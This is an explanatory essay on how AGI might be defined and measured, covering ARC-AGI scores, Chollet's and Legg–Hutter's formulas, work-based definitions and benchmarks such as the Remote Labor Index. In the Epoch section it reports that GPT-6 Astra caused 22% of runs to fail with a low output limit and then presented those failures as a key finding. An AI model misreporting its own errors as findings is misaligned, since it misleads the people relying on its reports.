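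Testing the whole system seems the better way to decide whether something is AGI, because the definition is about what a machine can do. Testing the model on its own is more useful for finding out why it fails. The objections about cost and reliability are important, but testers can check them directly by giving a system a task that lasts several weeks and seeing whether it still remembers what it needs. A system that passed would have overcome the weakness that the zero represents and would deserve a higher score.

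### Do the tests measure the same abilities in machines?

The most fundamental objection concerns construct validity. Psychologists have decades of evidence about what their tests measure in people, but zxsimon points out that little exists for LLMs. The same test can depend on one ability in a person and on something quite different in a machine.

Repeating a list of words in a new order tests people's working memory because they can't look back at the list after the examiner reads it out. An LLM still has the whole list in its context window, so the task is more like rearranging words on a sheet of paper. GPT-4's full marks for working memory with text therefore don't mean that it held information in mind as a person does.

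CHC theory is also limited because it describes how abilities vary between people. People who are good at mathematics also tend to have good working memory, partly because long calculations require keeping intermediate steps in mind. But GPT-5 scored 100% for mathematics and 40% for working memory. Its zero for long-term storage is even stranger, since a person who couldn't retain anything new would never have learned calculus. Developers train an LLM on a vast amount of text and then largely fix its knowledge, so it can do calculus without being able to learn much more.

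There is some evidence that AI systems' abilities are correlated too. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies which found that many of these abilities rise with the amount of computing power used in training. This could produce a pattern like the general factor in people, though the cause might be different. Large cities tend to have more hospitals and more theatres than small ones because they have more people and more money, but the number of theatres doesn't measure the quality of medical care. To find out whether the ten human abilities are also the right categories for machines, researchers would need to test many different systems and see which scores rise and fall together among models of similar size.

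Hendrycks and colleagues reply that testing for specific human abilities is better than relying on broad tasks, which a machine might complete by using its strengths to work around its weaknesses. This is a reasonable defence of the list as a way to find gaps. A machine that cannot remember yesterday's conversation has a real limitation, whether or not memory is a separate component of its design. The list is less convincing as proof that nothing is missing, because a machine could have weaknesses that psychologists never needed to test for in people.

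Burnell and colleagues accept that parts of human cognition may be irrelevant to machines and that machines have abilities people lack, such as sensing distances with lasers. They present their ten faculties as a starting point and say that researchers still have to show how each one relates to performance on real tasks. For example, they expect a system that plans badly to struggle with long projects, and one with poor social understanding to struggle in complicated dealings with people. Testing those predictions on many systems would show whether a profile designed around the human mind also helps predict how machines perform.

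## Can AGI be defined by how well a system learns new tasks?

François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, but doesn't say how efficient it must be to count as AGI. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs his ARC-AGI tests, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

### Why skill alone is weak evidence

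Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that developers can make a system as skilled at a task as they like by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge. A person who plays chess well had to learn it, so they must be good at learning and could probably have learned many other things, whereas a chess program's skill may come entirely from its programmers. Chollet concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to learn a broad range of new tasks.

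He uses the same point to answer the complaint that critics move the goalposts whenever a machine succeeds. In his view, people who saw intelligence in chess programs were crediting the programs with their engineers' intelligence. He accepts that skill is the right measure when people only want the task done. Someone who buys a chess computer to play against, for example, has no reason to care how it learned.

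Chollet's definition has four parts:

- **Scope** is the set of tasks on which testers compare the learners.
- **Priors** are the relevant things a learner knew at the start.
- **Experience** is the relevant information it receives while learning.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is how much of what it needs in the test was missing from its practice.

For a single task, a simplified version of his formula is

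intelligence = D / (P + E)

where D is the generalisation difficulty, P is the priors and E is the experience, each measured as a share of the information needed to do the task. The full formula averages the results over every task in the scope and gives more weight to more valuable skills.

Suppose that playing a new card game well takes ten equally important tricks, and only five of them come up in practice games. D is then 0.5. The first learner already knows one of those five, learns the other four the first time it sees them, and works out the five tricks that never came up in practice on its own. Its P is 0.1 and its E is 0.4, so its score is 0.5/(0.1 + 0.4), or 1.

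The second learner's programmers built in six tricks, including all five that practice doesn't reveal. It learns each of the other four only after seeing it six times. Its P is 0.6. Its E is 2.4, because a lesson counts again each time the learner fails to absorb it. It scores 0.5/3, or about 0.17. Both learners now know all ten tricks and win equally often, but the first is six times as intelligent by this measure.

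Real tasks do not come divided into parts that can be counted. Chollet's formula measures information by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would do the task. Nobody can calculate this exactly, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for scoring them.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as an imaginary conversation, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. A retired judge may take months to learn a new computer system and still give wiser advice than a student who learns it in a day. Chollet's definition would rank the student higher. That ranking seems right as a measure of the ability to learn, but a machine that learned quickly and knew almost nothing would not yet be much use.

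### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet published the first ARC puzzles in 2019. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. The puzzles require only basic ideas, such as objects and counting, which Chollet chose to be as close as possible to what people are born with. He tried to give people and machines the same prior knowledge and the same small amount of experience.

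ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but made the rules harder. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with simple games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal, predict what each action will do and plan a way to win. The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people, so it measures how much experience the system needed as well as whether it succeeded.

| Test | Released | Early score | Later score |
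|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 33%, at the start of the 2024 competition | 98.5%, June 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24%, November 2025 | 95.8%, November 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.43%, May 2026 | 100%, November 2026 |

The first early score is from ARC Prize (2024), which reported that the best competition score rose from 33% to 55.5% that year. The next competition's winning entry scored 24% at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). GPT-5.5's score of 0.43% is from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the later scores are from ARC Prize's list of results.

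The first two rows exaggerate the speed of progress, because competition entries run on limited hardware and the later scores come from large commercial models. But the winning competition score on ARC-AGI-2 also rose quickly, from 24% to 91.25% in a year, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Machines took more than five years to master the first test and less than six months to master the third.

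Chollet expected to keep replacing the tests. When OpenAI's model o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, he wrote that people would know AGI had arrived when it became impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. One advantage of this criterion is that developers cannot train for it in advance. A single such task is enough to show that a system falls short, but it is much harder to show that none exists, because the designers may not have thought of one yet.

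The criterion also depends on what "easy for people" means. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study in which 1,729 people recruited online averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles of the first test, although nearly every puzzle was solved by at least one person in ten. For ARC-AGI-2, the designers required at least two of the roughly nine or ten people who tried each puzzle to solve it within two attempts. These standards show only that some people can solve each puzzle, not that an ordinary person finds the whole test easy.

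### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in one harness and 99.9% in another. Both scores are for "semi-private" games, which are not among those published for practice. The scores differ because of what the model could remember between moves.

An AI system plays the game through a series of requests, each of which returns its next action. The Standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after each request, so the model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the reasoning and summarises the earlier conversation when it gets too long. ARC Prize says that the Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and that the Provider Adapter harness shows how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it.

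OpenAI had argued for the second approach in July 2026. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the reasoning of its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so the model had to work out each game afresh. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. ARC Prize replied that using the same settings for every company was fairer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

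Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% using the adapter with reasoning set to "none", 34 points higher than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

The score with the adapter is better for deciding whether a whole system is AGI, since people playing the games remember their reasoning between moves too. But ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, which Astra did not do. That is a reasonable test of whether a model can manage its own notes, but a strange requirement for general intelligence, because few people could meet it without their normal memory.

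Many reports, including TNW's own, mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW notes that the lower score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large for two months.

Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. These figures come from a different run with the adapter, which scored 98.6%. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to set the standard, but calculated each level's median only from the people who finished it, so the typical person who tried a level may have done worse than this median. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

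### Why ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI

ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it did not prove that Astra was AGI. It had said the same about any perfect score when it launched the test. Unlike running a shop or raising a child, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers every skill a person can learn, but the games test only a small part of that range.

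Counting actions also largely leaves out what a player knew before the game, which is one of the two terms in the denominator of Chollet's formula. It measures only the experience the player needs during the game. OpenAI could have trained Astra on thousands of similar games, in which case some of its efficiency would come from practice. Keeping the test games hidden prevents a model from memorising them but does not remove this advantage. Many people have also played video games for years, so prior practice can skew the comparison in favour of either side.

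Still, there is good evidence that Astra learned something during the games. It recorded rules and positions in its own algebraic shorthand and used these notes to plan several moves ahead. In a third harness, which let it write programs, it built a route-finder for a maze game, then added tools to handle combat and predict where the guards would move. A model that relied only on familiar solutions would have had less use for these tools.

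Two later models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, beat GPT-6 Astra in the Standard harness. The highest scores in this table come from ARC Prize's list, and the Standard scores from ARC Prize's Astra report and Faisal.

| Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

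These models' highest scores are almost tied, but their scores in the Standard harness are more than 30 points apart. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its own agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, although the higher score was for the public games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a smaller, open model that scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard, running on one graphics card for nine hours. It kept files of the rules it had confirmed and the ideas it had ruled out, and it learned each game without any change to the model itself.

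Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. If those tasks are easy for people but hard for machines, the current systems will not count as AGI by Chollet's criterion, despite their perfect or nearly perfect scores on the earlier tests.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

The ARC-AGI tests have a narrow scope. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence goes to the other extreme and covers every environment that a computer could simulate. An agent does not know in advance which environment it is in, so it has to learn, and a fast learner collects more reward. The formula is

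Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its score. E is the set of environments, μ is one of them, and Σ adds up the results for all of them. V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits. The factor 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> halves an environment's weight for every extra bit, so simple environments count most.

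Suppose there are only three environments. In the first, the same button always gives a reward. In the second, the rewarding button alternates between left and right. The third is a maze. If their shortest programs are 2, 3 and 5 bits long, their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. Real programs would be much longer, but the arithmetic would be the same.

| Agent | Same button | Alternating buttons | Maze | Plain average | Weighted score |
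|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.63 | 0.21 |

Agent A's weighted score is 0.9/4 + 0.8/8 + 0.1/32, or about 0.33. Agent B has the higher unweighted average because it is perfect at the maze, but A has the higher weighted score because it is better in the simple environments.

Nobody can calculate the real score, because there are infinitely many environments and no general method can find the shortest program for each one. Proving that a 500-bit program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one. Some of those may run for a very long time, and Turing proved that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Researchers can still estimate the score by testing an agent on a sample of environments, as Legg and the computer scientist Joel Veness did in 2011.

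A deeper problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Suppose another language has a short command for mazes, so that the maze takes 2 bits and the first environment takes 5. The two environments then swap weights. Agent A's score falls to 0.15 and agent B's rises to 0.32, so B now ranks as more intelligent, although neither agent has changed.

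The usual defence is that switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. Those bits matter little when the programs being compared are very long, but universal intelligence gives most weight to short ones. An extra 100 bits would divide an environment's weight by 2<sup>100</sup>, more than a million trillion trillion.

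Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed how seriously the choice of reference machine can affect results in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). They studied AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had designed to get the highest possible score. For some reference machines, the simplest environments punish the agent forever if it departs from a particular routine. With such a machine, AIXI never tries anything else, however badly the routine works in other environments. Leike and Hutter also proved that any fixed, computable way of behaving, even a useless one, can score close to the maximum on a suitably chosen reference machine.

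Nobody would choose such a strange machine in practice, and an agent that does well on all ordinary machines can reasonably be called intelligent. But the formula does not specify which machines are ordinary, so people have to judge that themselves. Two similar agents could still rank differently under two sensible choices of machine.

### The Relativity of AGI

Choosing a reference machine is an indirect way of deciding how much each environment counts. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes that choice explicit. Instead of asking whether an agent is AGI, Majumdar asks whether this statement is true:

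AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

A is the agent, T is a family of tasks, and μ is now the probability of meeting each task. Π is the performance measure, and B is a budget of time, memory, computing power, practice and tools. An agent must meet nine requirements to qualify, including learning within a task, using earlier experience on new tasks, coping with small changes and judging its own chances of success accurately.

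The requirement for breadth is

Pr(Π ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

which means that the agent must reach a performance of at least θ on a large enough share of tasks. If θ is a mark of 70% and δ is 5%, the agent has to get at least 70% on 95 tasks out of every 100 that it is likely to meet.

Majumdar proves that the same agent can be AGI for one distribution of tasks and fail for another. The proof uses one task that the agent does well and one that it does badly, and compares a world containing only the first with a world containing only the second. For example, an assistant that writes good letters but cannot read maps might qualify in a letter-writing office and fail in a delivery firm. The theorem is a reason to name the tasks when calling a system AGI, though it does not make every choice of tasks equally sensible. The word "tall" also depends on a comparison, and people use it without confusion because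 they usually know which comparison is meant.

The same approach explains Astra's two scores. The games and the scoring rule were the same, but the adapter changed the model's budget by letting it keep its reasoning. The claim that Astra scored 99.9% is incomplete without that condition.

Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can stop an agent from being AGI, but the theorem does not support this. When tasks that the agent fails are added, the theorem guarantees that it will lose its AGI status only if their share of the new mix is larger than δ, the failure rate that the definition allows. An arbitrarily small change is enough only if the agent is already at that limit. If the limit is 5% and the agent currently fails 1% of tasks, slightly more than 4% of its tasks would have to be replaced with ones it always fails.

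A related theorem about robustness contains a mistake. According to the theorem, an agent fails the requirement if a change harms its performance on any share of tasks above zero. But the requirement allows a certain share of failures, so this is true only if that share is zero.

Majumdar's most ambitious result is that AGI is undecidable. The result relies on Rice's theorem, which states that no program can correctly determine from the code of every possible program whether it has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Majumdar concludes that no program can correctly certify AGI in every case, and that an AI system cannot do so for itself or for an improved successor.

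Rice's theorem probably does not apply here, because it concerns programs that may run forever and Majumdar's agents have limited budgets. If an agent has to finish each task within an hour, a tester can run it for an hour and look at the result. With a finite list of tasks and a fixed limit on computation, the tester could in principle check the agent on every task, although this might take far too long in practice.

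Even if the theorem applies, it rules out only a perfect checker that works on every possible agent. Engineers could still prove something about one particular system, and testers could still gather strong evidence by sampling. Suppose testers choose 100 tasks at random from the distribution they care about, and the agent succeeds at all of them. If its true failure rate were 5% or more, the chance of 100 successes would be at most 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%. An AI system could run the same test on its successor.

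The testers would still have to make sure the tasks they sampled resembled those the system would be used for. That is difficult for a broad ability such as learning, but somewhat easier for paid work, because employers already know a good deal about which tasks their staff do and how often.

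## Is doing expert work across many jobs the same as AGI?

A large set of programs, each good at only one thing, could do expert work across many jobs without any of them being general. Several definitions of AGI still measure it by work. This is practical because employers already know what the work is and can tell whether someone has done it well. But these definitions rarely include a method for adding up work across jobs, and the choice of method can determine whether a machine with uneven abilities counts as AGI.

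### Four definitions based on work

Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test in *AI Magazine* in 2005. To pass, machines would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay, and he suggested measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs they could do acceptably. Nilsson reasoned that human-level AI would make it possible to automate most paid work, but he did not claim that whatever automates most paid work must be human-level AI. He wanted one system that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than thousands of systems each built for one job. His test leaves open what "acceptably" means and whether a rare job, such as deep-sea diving, counts as much as a common one, such as cashiering.

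OpenAI's charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, sets the higher standard of outperforming people at "most economically valuable work". "Most" could refer to tasks, hours or wages. OpenAI also used the plural "highly autonomous systems", so a collection of specialised programs might qualify. It did not say how much human supervision "highly autonomous" allows, and it did not exclude physical work such as nursing and building.

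In *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading* (2025), Julian Togelius, an AI researcher at New York University, describes a system that could do about 90% of economically important tasks, apart from those that involve handling physical objects. It would need only a simple prompt or a single example, and it would have to compete with an average professional on quality, speed and cost.

Togelius offered this as the best definition he could think of, then argued that it fails too. Which tasks are economically important depends on the technology of the time. Monks used to copy books by hand, and typesetting was a job until desktop publishing. He says the definition, taken literally, implies that civilisation has already reached AGI several times.

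The printing press is a weak comparison for an AI that does expert work across many jobs. It replaced scribes, but copying books was never 90% of intellectual work, and a press could only print. Machines may well have taken over most of the mental tasks of some earlier economy, but that took many different machines.

Togelius also considers fixing the list at the tasks that were valuable in January 2025, but objects that AGI would then mean something else a year later. The meaning would change only if someone updated the list. Governments set carbon emissions targets relative to 1990, for example, and those targets do not change each year. His objection to including all future tasks is stronger, because nobody could test a machine on jobs that do not exist yet.

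Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, would instead keep the list secret. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026) proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which a judge designs several days of work on a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. For example, the machine might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback throughout. It passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. Developers cannot prepare for a particular job, and the training period tests whether the machine can learn.

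Ng does not say how many jobs the machine has to try, and passing the call-centre trial would be evidence about only one job. He also leaves unclear whether the skilled human already knows the job. Someone with ten years' experience answering calls would be much harder to match than a good lawyer who had just done the same two days of training.

### How one system can both pass and fail

Suppose a firm employs a clerk, a bookkeeper and a lawyer, and each job consists of three tasks. An AI system does two of the tasks in each job better than the employee but cannot do the third.

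| Job | Pay per hour | Tasks the system does better | Task it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | $20 | Sorting email (15 hours), entering data (15 hours) | Calming angry customers (10 hours) |
| Bookkeeper | $30 | Recording invoices (20 hours), checking receipts (10 hours) | Resolving disputed bills (10 hours) |
| Lawyer | $100 | Summarising cases (5 hours), drafting standard letters (5 hours) | Negotiating settlements (30 hours) |

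The system outperforms people at six of the nine tasks, or 67%, and those tasks take up 70 of the 120 hours, or 58%. By either measure, it does more than half of the work. But those tasks account for only $2,500 of the firm's $6,000 in weekly wages, or 42%. None of the three jobs consists entirely of tasks the system can do, so it scores zero out of three if it has to do whole jobs.

Supervision can also change the result. If the staff need a quarter of the original time to check the system's work, the system saves only 52.5 hours, or 44% of the total, so it no longer does most of the work by hours either. Counting tasks is the easiest measure to manipulate. If the firm divided "negotiating settlements" into ten smaller tasks, the system would do six of 18, or 33%, even though the work had not changed.

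Some researchers think the present economy is the wrong basis for a test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to benchmarks that choose fields by their share of GDP, because many tasks are not worth the price of the most advanced models. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. GDPx is a sensible way to track expensive models, but a high score would not show that a system outperformed people at most work.

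### What uneven abilities do to whole jobs

A system with a jagged profile may be able to do most tasks but few complete jobs. In an economy where every job consists of ten tasks, a system that can do 90% of all tasks, as Togelius's definition requires, cannot complete any job if each one includes one task it cannot do. If all its failures are in the same tenth of jobs, it can complete the other 90%. If the failures are scattered at random, its chance of being able to complete a given job is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%.

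A system can therefore be "better than humans at most work" when measured task by task, even if it cannot do all of any one person's job. It could still put people out of work. In the firm above, the system does the work that fills three-quarters of the clerk's hours, so an office with four such clerks could give the remaining work to one of them and dismiss the other three. Under the whole-job standard, this would not count as an achievement of the system.

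### A collection of specialists and a general learner

Suppose an insurance company owns 500 programs, each the best in the world at one task, such as pricing a policy or spotting a forged signature. Together they might automate most of the company's work. But when the government introduces a new tax form, none of them can learn to fill it in, and engineers have to build another program. Adding a program that sends each task to the right specialist would make the collection look like a single system, but it still couldn't learn to fill in the new form.

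A general learner at the level of an average adult would have the opposite strengths. On its first day it could not do accounting, law or medicine. Employers would prefer trained professionals or specialised software, so it would automate very little. But it could learn the new tax form from a colleague's explanation, as a new employee would. If its owner could copy it after training, it might need to learn bookkeeping only once for its copies to fill thousands of posts.

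OpenAI's definition would favour the 500 programs, although the learner is closer to what people mean by "general". Nilsson's requirement that a system be teachable and Ng's training period both correct for this by taking learning into account. Goldfeder and colleagues' proposal to measure how fast a system learns, made for their "superhuman adaptable intelligence", does the same.

Current LLMs fall between the two. A single model can write a contract, fix a program and plan a holiday, but developers also train models for particular kinds of work. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra mentions "targeted training for professional environments". A high score on office tasks may reflect this training as well as a broad ability to learn.

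### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported an attempt to automate its own jobs. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders checked the results against the requirements a human employee would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task to the model.

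Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 65%. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn that the models may have met the easier requirements, so this score does not mean they were 65% of the way to automating the work. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

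Hong and colleagues removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping a task once a model can do it keeps the test difficult, but the score then leaves out work that machines already do.

A second round of tests in November included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did analyse a data centre to the standard Epoch would expect of a contractor. The tests cover work at one small research organisation, so they are better evidence that benchmark scores can mislead than of how much work AI can do across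 the economy.

### Why different tests of paid work disagree

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, compared with 53.6% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Kan and colleagues describe the benchmark as one of the few for agents that try to be comprehensive. On AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1%. Scores differ widely across other sets of tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5% on Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, which cover multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting, but only about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects.

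A similar gap appeared in 2025. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, released that September, used tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Experts compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in just under half of the comparisons. A month later, the best AI agent on the Remote Labor Index completed only 2.5% of projects. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes the difference to the content and context of the tasks. GDPval gave models a clearly specified task and the files they needed, while the Remote Labor Index required a finished commission, often involving video or 3D models.

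The index consists of 240 real projects from the freelance website Upwork, in 23 fields including architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours and were worth more than $144,000 in total, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index. Human evaluators compare the machine's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

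| System | Reported | Projects done acceptably |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The November results come from Anthropic's comparisons, as reported by Hinchcliffe (2026) in *The Looming Labor Cliff*. In 13 months, the best score rose from the equivalent of 6 projects to about 99, partly because of better harnesses. In the July tests, each model had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a separate AI critic that sent poor work back for revision, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Fable 5 could spend $150 on a project and the other models $50.

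Even 41.3% is less than "most" of these projects, and the index covers only work that people can deliver as digital files. Hinchcliffe cautions that the figure is not the share of the world's jobs that AI could take. A freelance project also has a clear brief and a definite end, while many employees spend much of their time working out what needs doing.

Judging the work also takes skill. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, the AI accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with the 6.25% that people had accepted. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture that did not match its 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice. An employer who relied on AI to check AI's work could likewise accept poor work.

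### Task length and reliability

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) summarises a system's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The curve can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>k</sup>)

Here P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k is how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR uses the same curve to find the shorter task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time.

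In November 2025 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people 4 hours 49 minutes, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. At 80% reliability the order reversed, with 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 32 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Stronger models have since replaced both, but the comparison shows why a single task length can mislead. A system that can do "five-hour tasks" may fail at half of them, which is too often for a job such as bookkeeping.

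Task length also works poorly as a measure outside software. The Center for AI Safety found that models succeeded no less often on Remote Labor Index projects that had taken people longer. Current models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they fail to transcribe music that a skilled professional could write down quickly. A model that can complete day-long programming tasks therefore may not be able to do a day's work in another job.

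### World-class mathematics

The mathematical results of 2026 are much stronger evidence of expertise than any of these scores. For over a decade, mathematicians could prove only that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered this bound to 240, and GPT-6 Astra helped lower it to 186. Astra also improved part of a bound on unusually large gaps between primes that had stood for more than 80 years. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers used those models to solve two open problems in black hole physics.

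OpenAI also announced a proposed solution to a more famous problem, Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness, which is about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. The AGI Society points out that an unreleased model produced the proposed proof, and that OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra only to put it in a form a computer could check. It warns against crediting one system with the combined abilities of several. The same caution applies to claims that "AI" outperforms people at most work if the evidence comes from a different model for each kind of work.

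These results are weaker evidence of breadth because a famous open problem has an exact statement and a proof can be checked line by line. Most jobs have neither exactly stated problems nor answers that can be checked this way. For example, a proof checker could not confirm which experiment to run or which of ten findings a reader needs to know.

The scientific discovery section of OpenAI's Astra announcement quotes Greg Burnham of Epoch AI as saying "end of one era, start of another". But the following month, he and other researchers reported that Astra had mistaken its own faulty settings for a discovery. Astra's strengths differ even within technical work. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model set a record on Epoch's mathematics index but trailed Fable 5.1 on its software index.

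### Is work the right thing to measure?

The iPhone has made Apple enormous profits, and nobody takes this as a sign that it is intelligent. This is a decisive objection to defining AGI by the money a product earns, as in the profit threshold that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed. The objection is weaker against definitions based on work, because an iPhone does not do its owner's job. The spreadsheet is a better counterexample to those definitions, because it took over a lot of arithmetic that bookkeepers once did by hand, yet has no general intelligence.

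One reply is that AI's effects matter more than its intelligence. The blogger amistrongeryet, in *Beyond the Turing Test*, thinks the key question is now whether AI can "hold down a job", not whether it can think. For a government planning unemployment benefits, this is largely right, because a town whose clerks lose their jobs needs the same help this year whether they were replaced by 500 specialised programs or one general system.

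The two towns may need different help later. Togelius notes that when machines take over old tasks, people find new things to pay each other for. Freelance work shows signs of this. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI with Upwork, found that clients were combining skills in new ways and that projects involving AI had larger budgets and more hours, though this does not establish that freelancers as a whole had more work. If the machines were specialised programs, people would do the new jobs until engineers automated each one. A general system that learned as quickly and cheaply as a person could compete for those jobs from the start. A government would therefore need to know how general the machines were to judge whether retraining would help the clerks.

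## Has AGI been reached?

Machines met the loosest definitions of AGI by 2023, but nobody has shown that any machine meets the most demanding ones. In February 2026 four researchers argued in Nature that current LLMs are AGI. In September OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive made similar claims about a single model, GPT-6 Astra. Most of their critics accept the models' test results but dispute what those results prove.

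### The argument that LLMs are already AGI

In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that LLMs were AGI because of the breadth of their abilities. They relied on breadth because the models of the time did many tasks badly. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) could also cite strong performance, including gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solutions to doctoral exam problems, and scientific hypotheses that experiments later confirmed.

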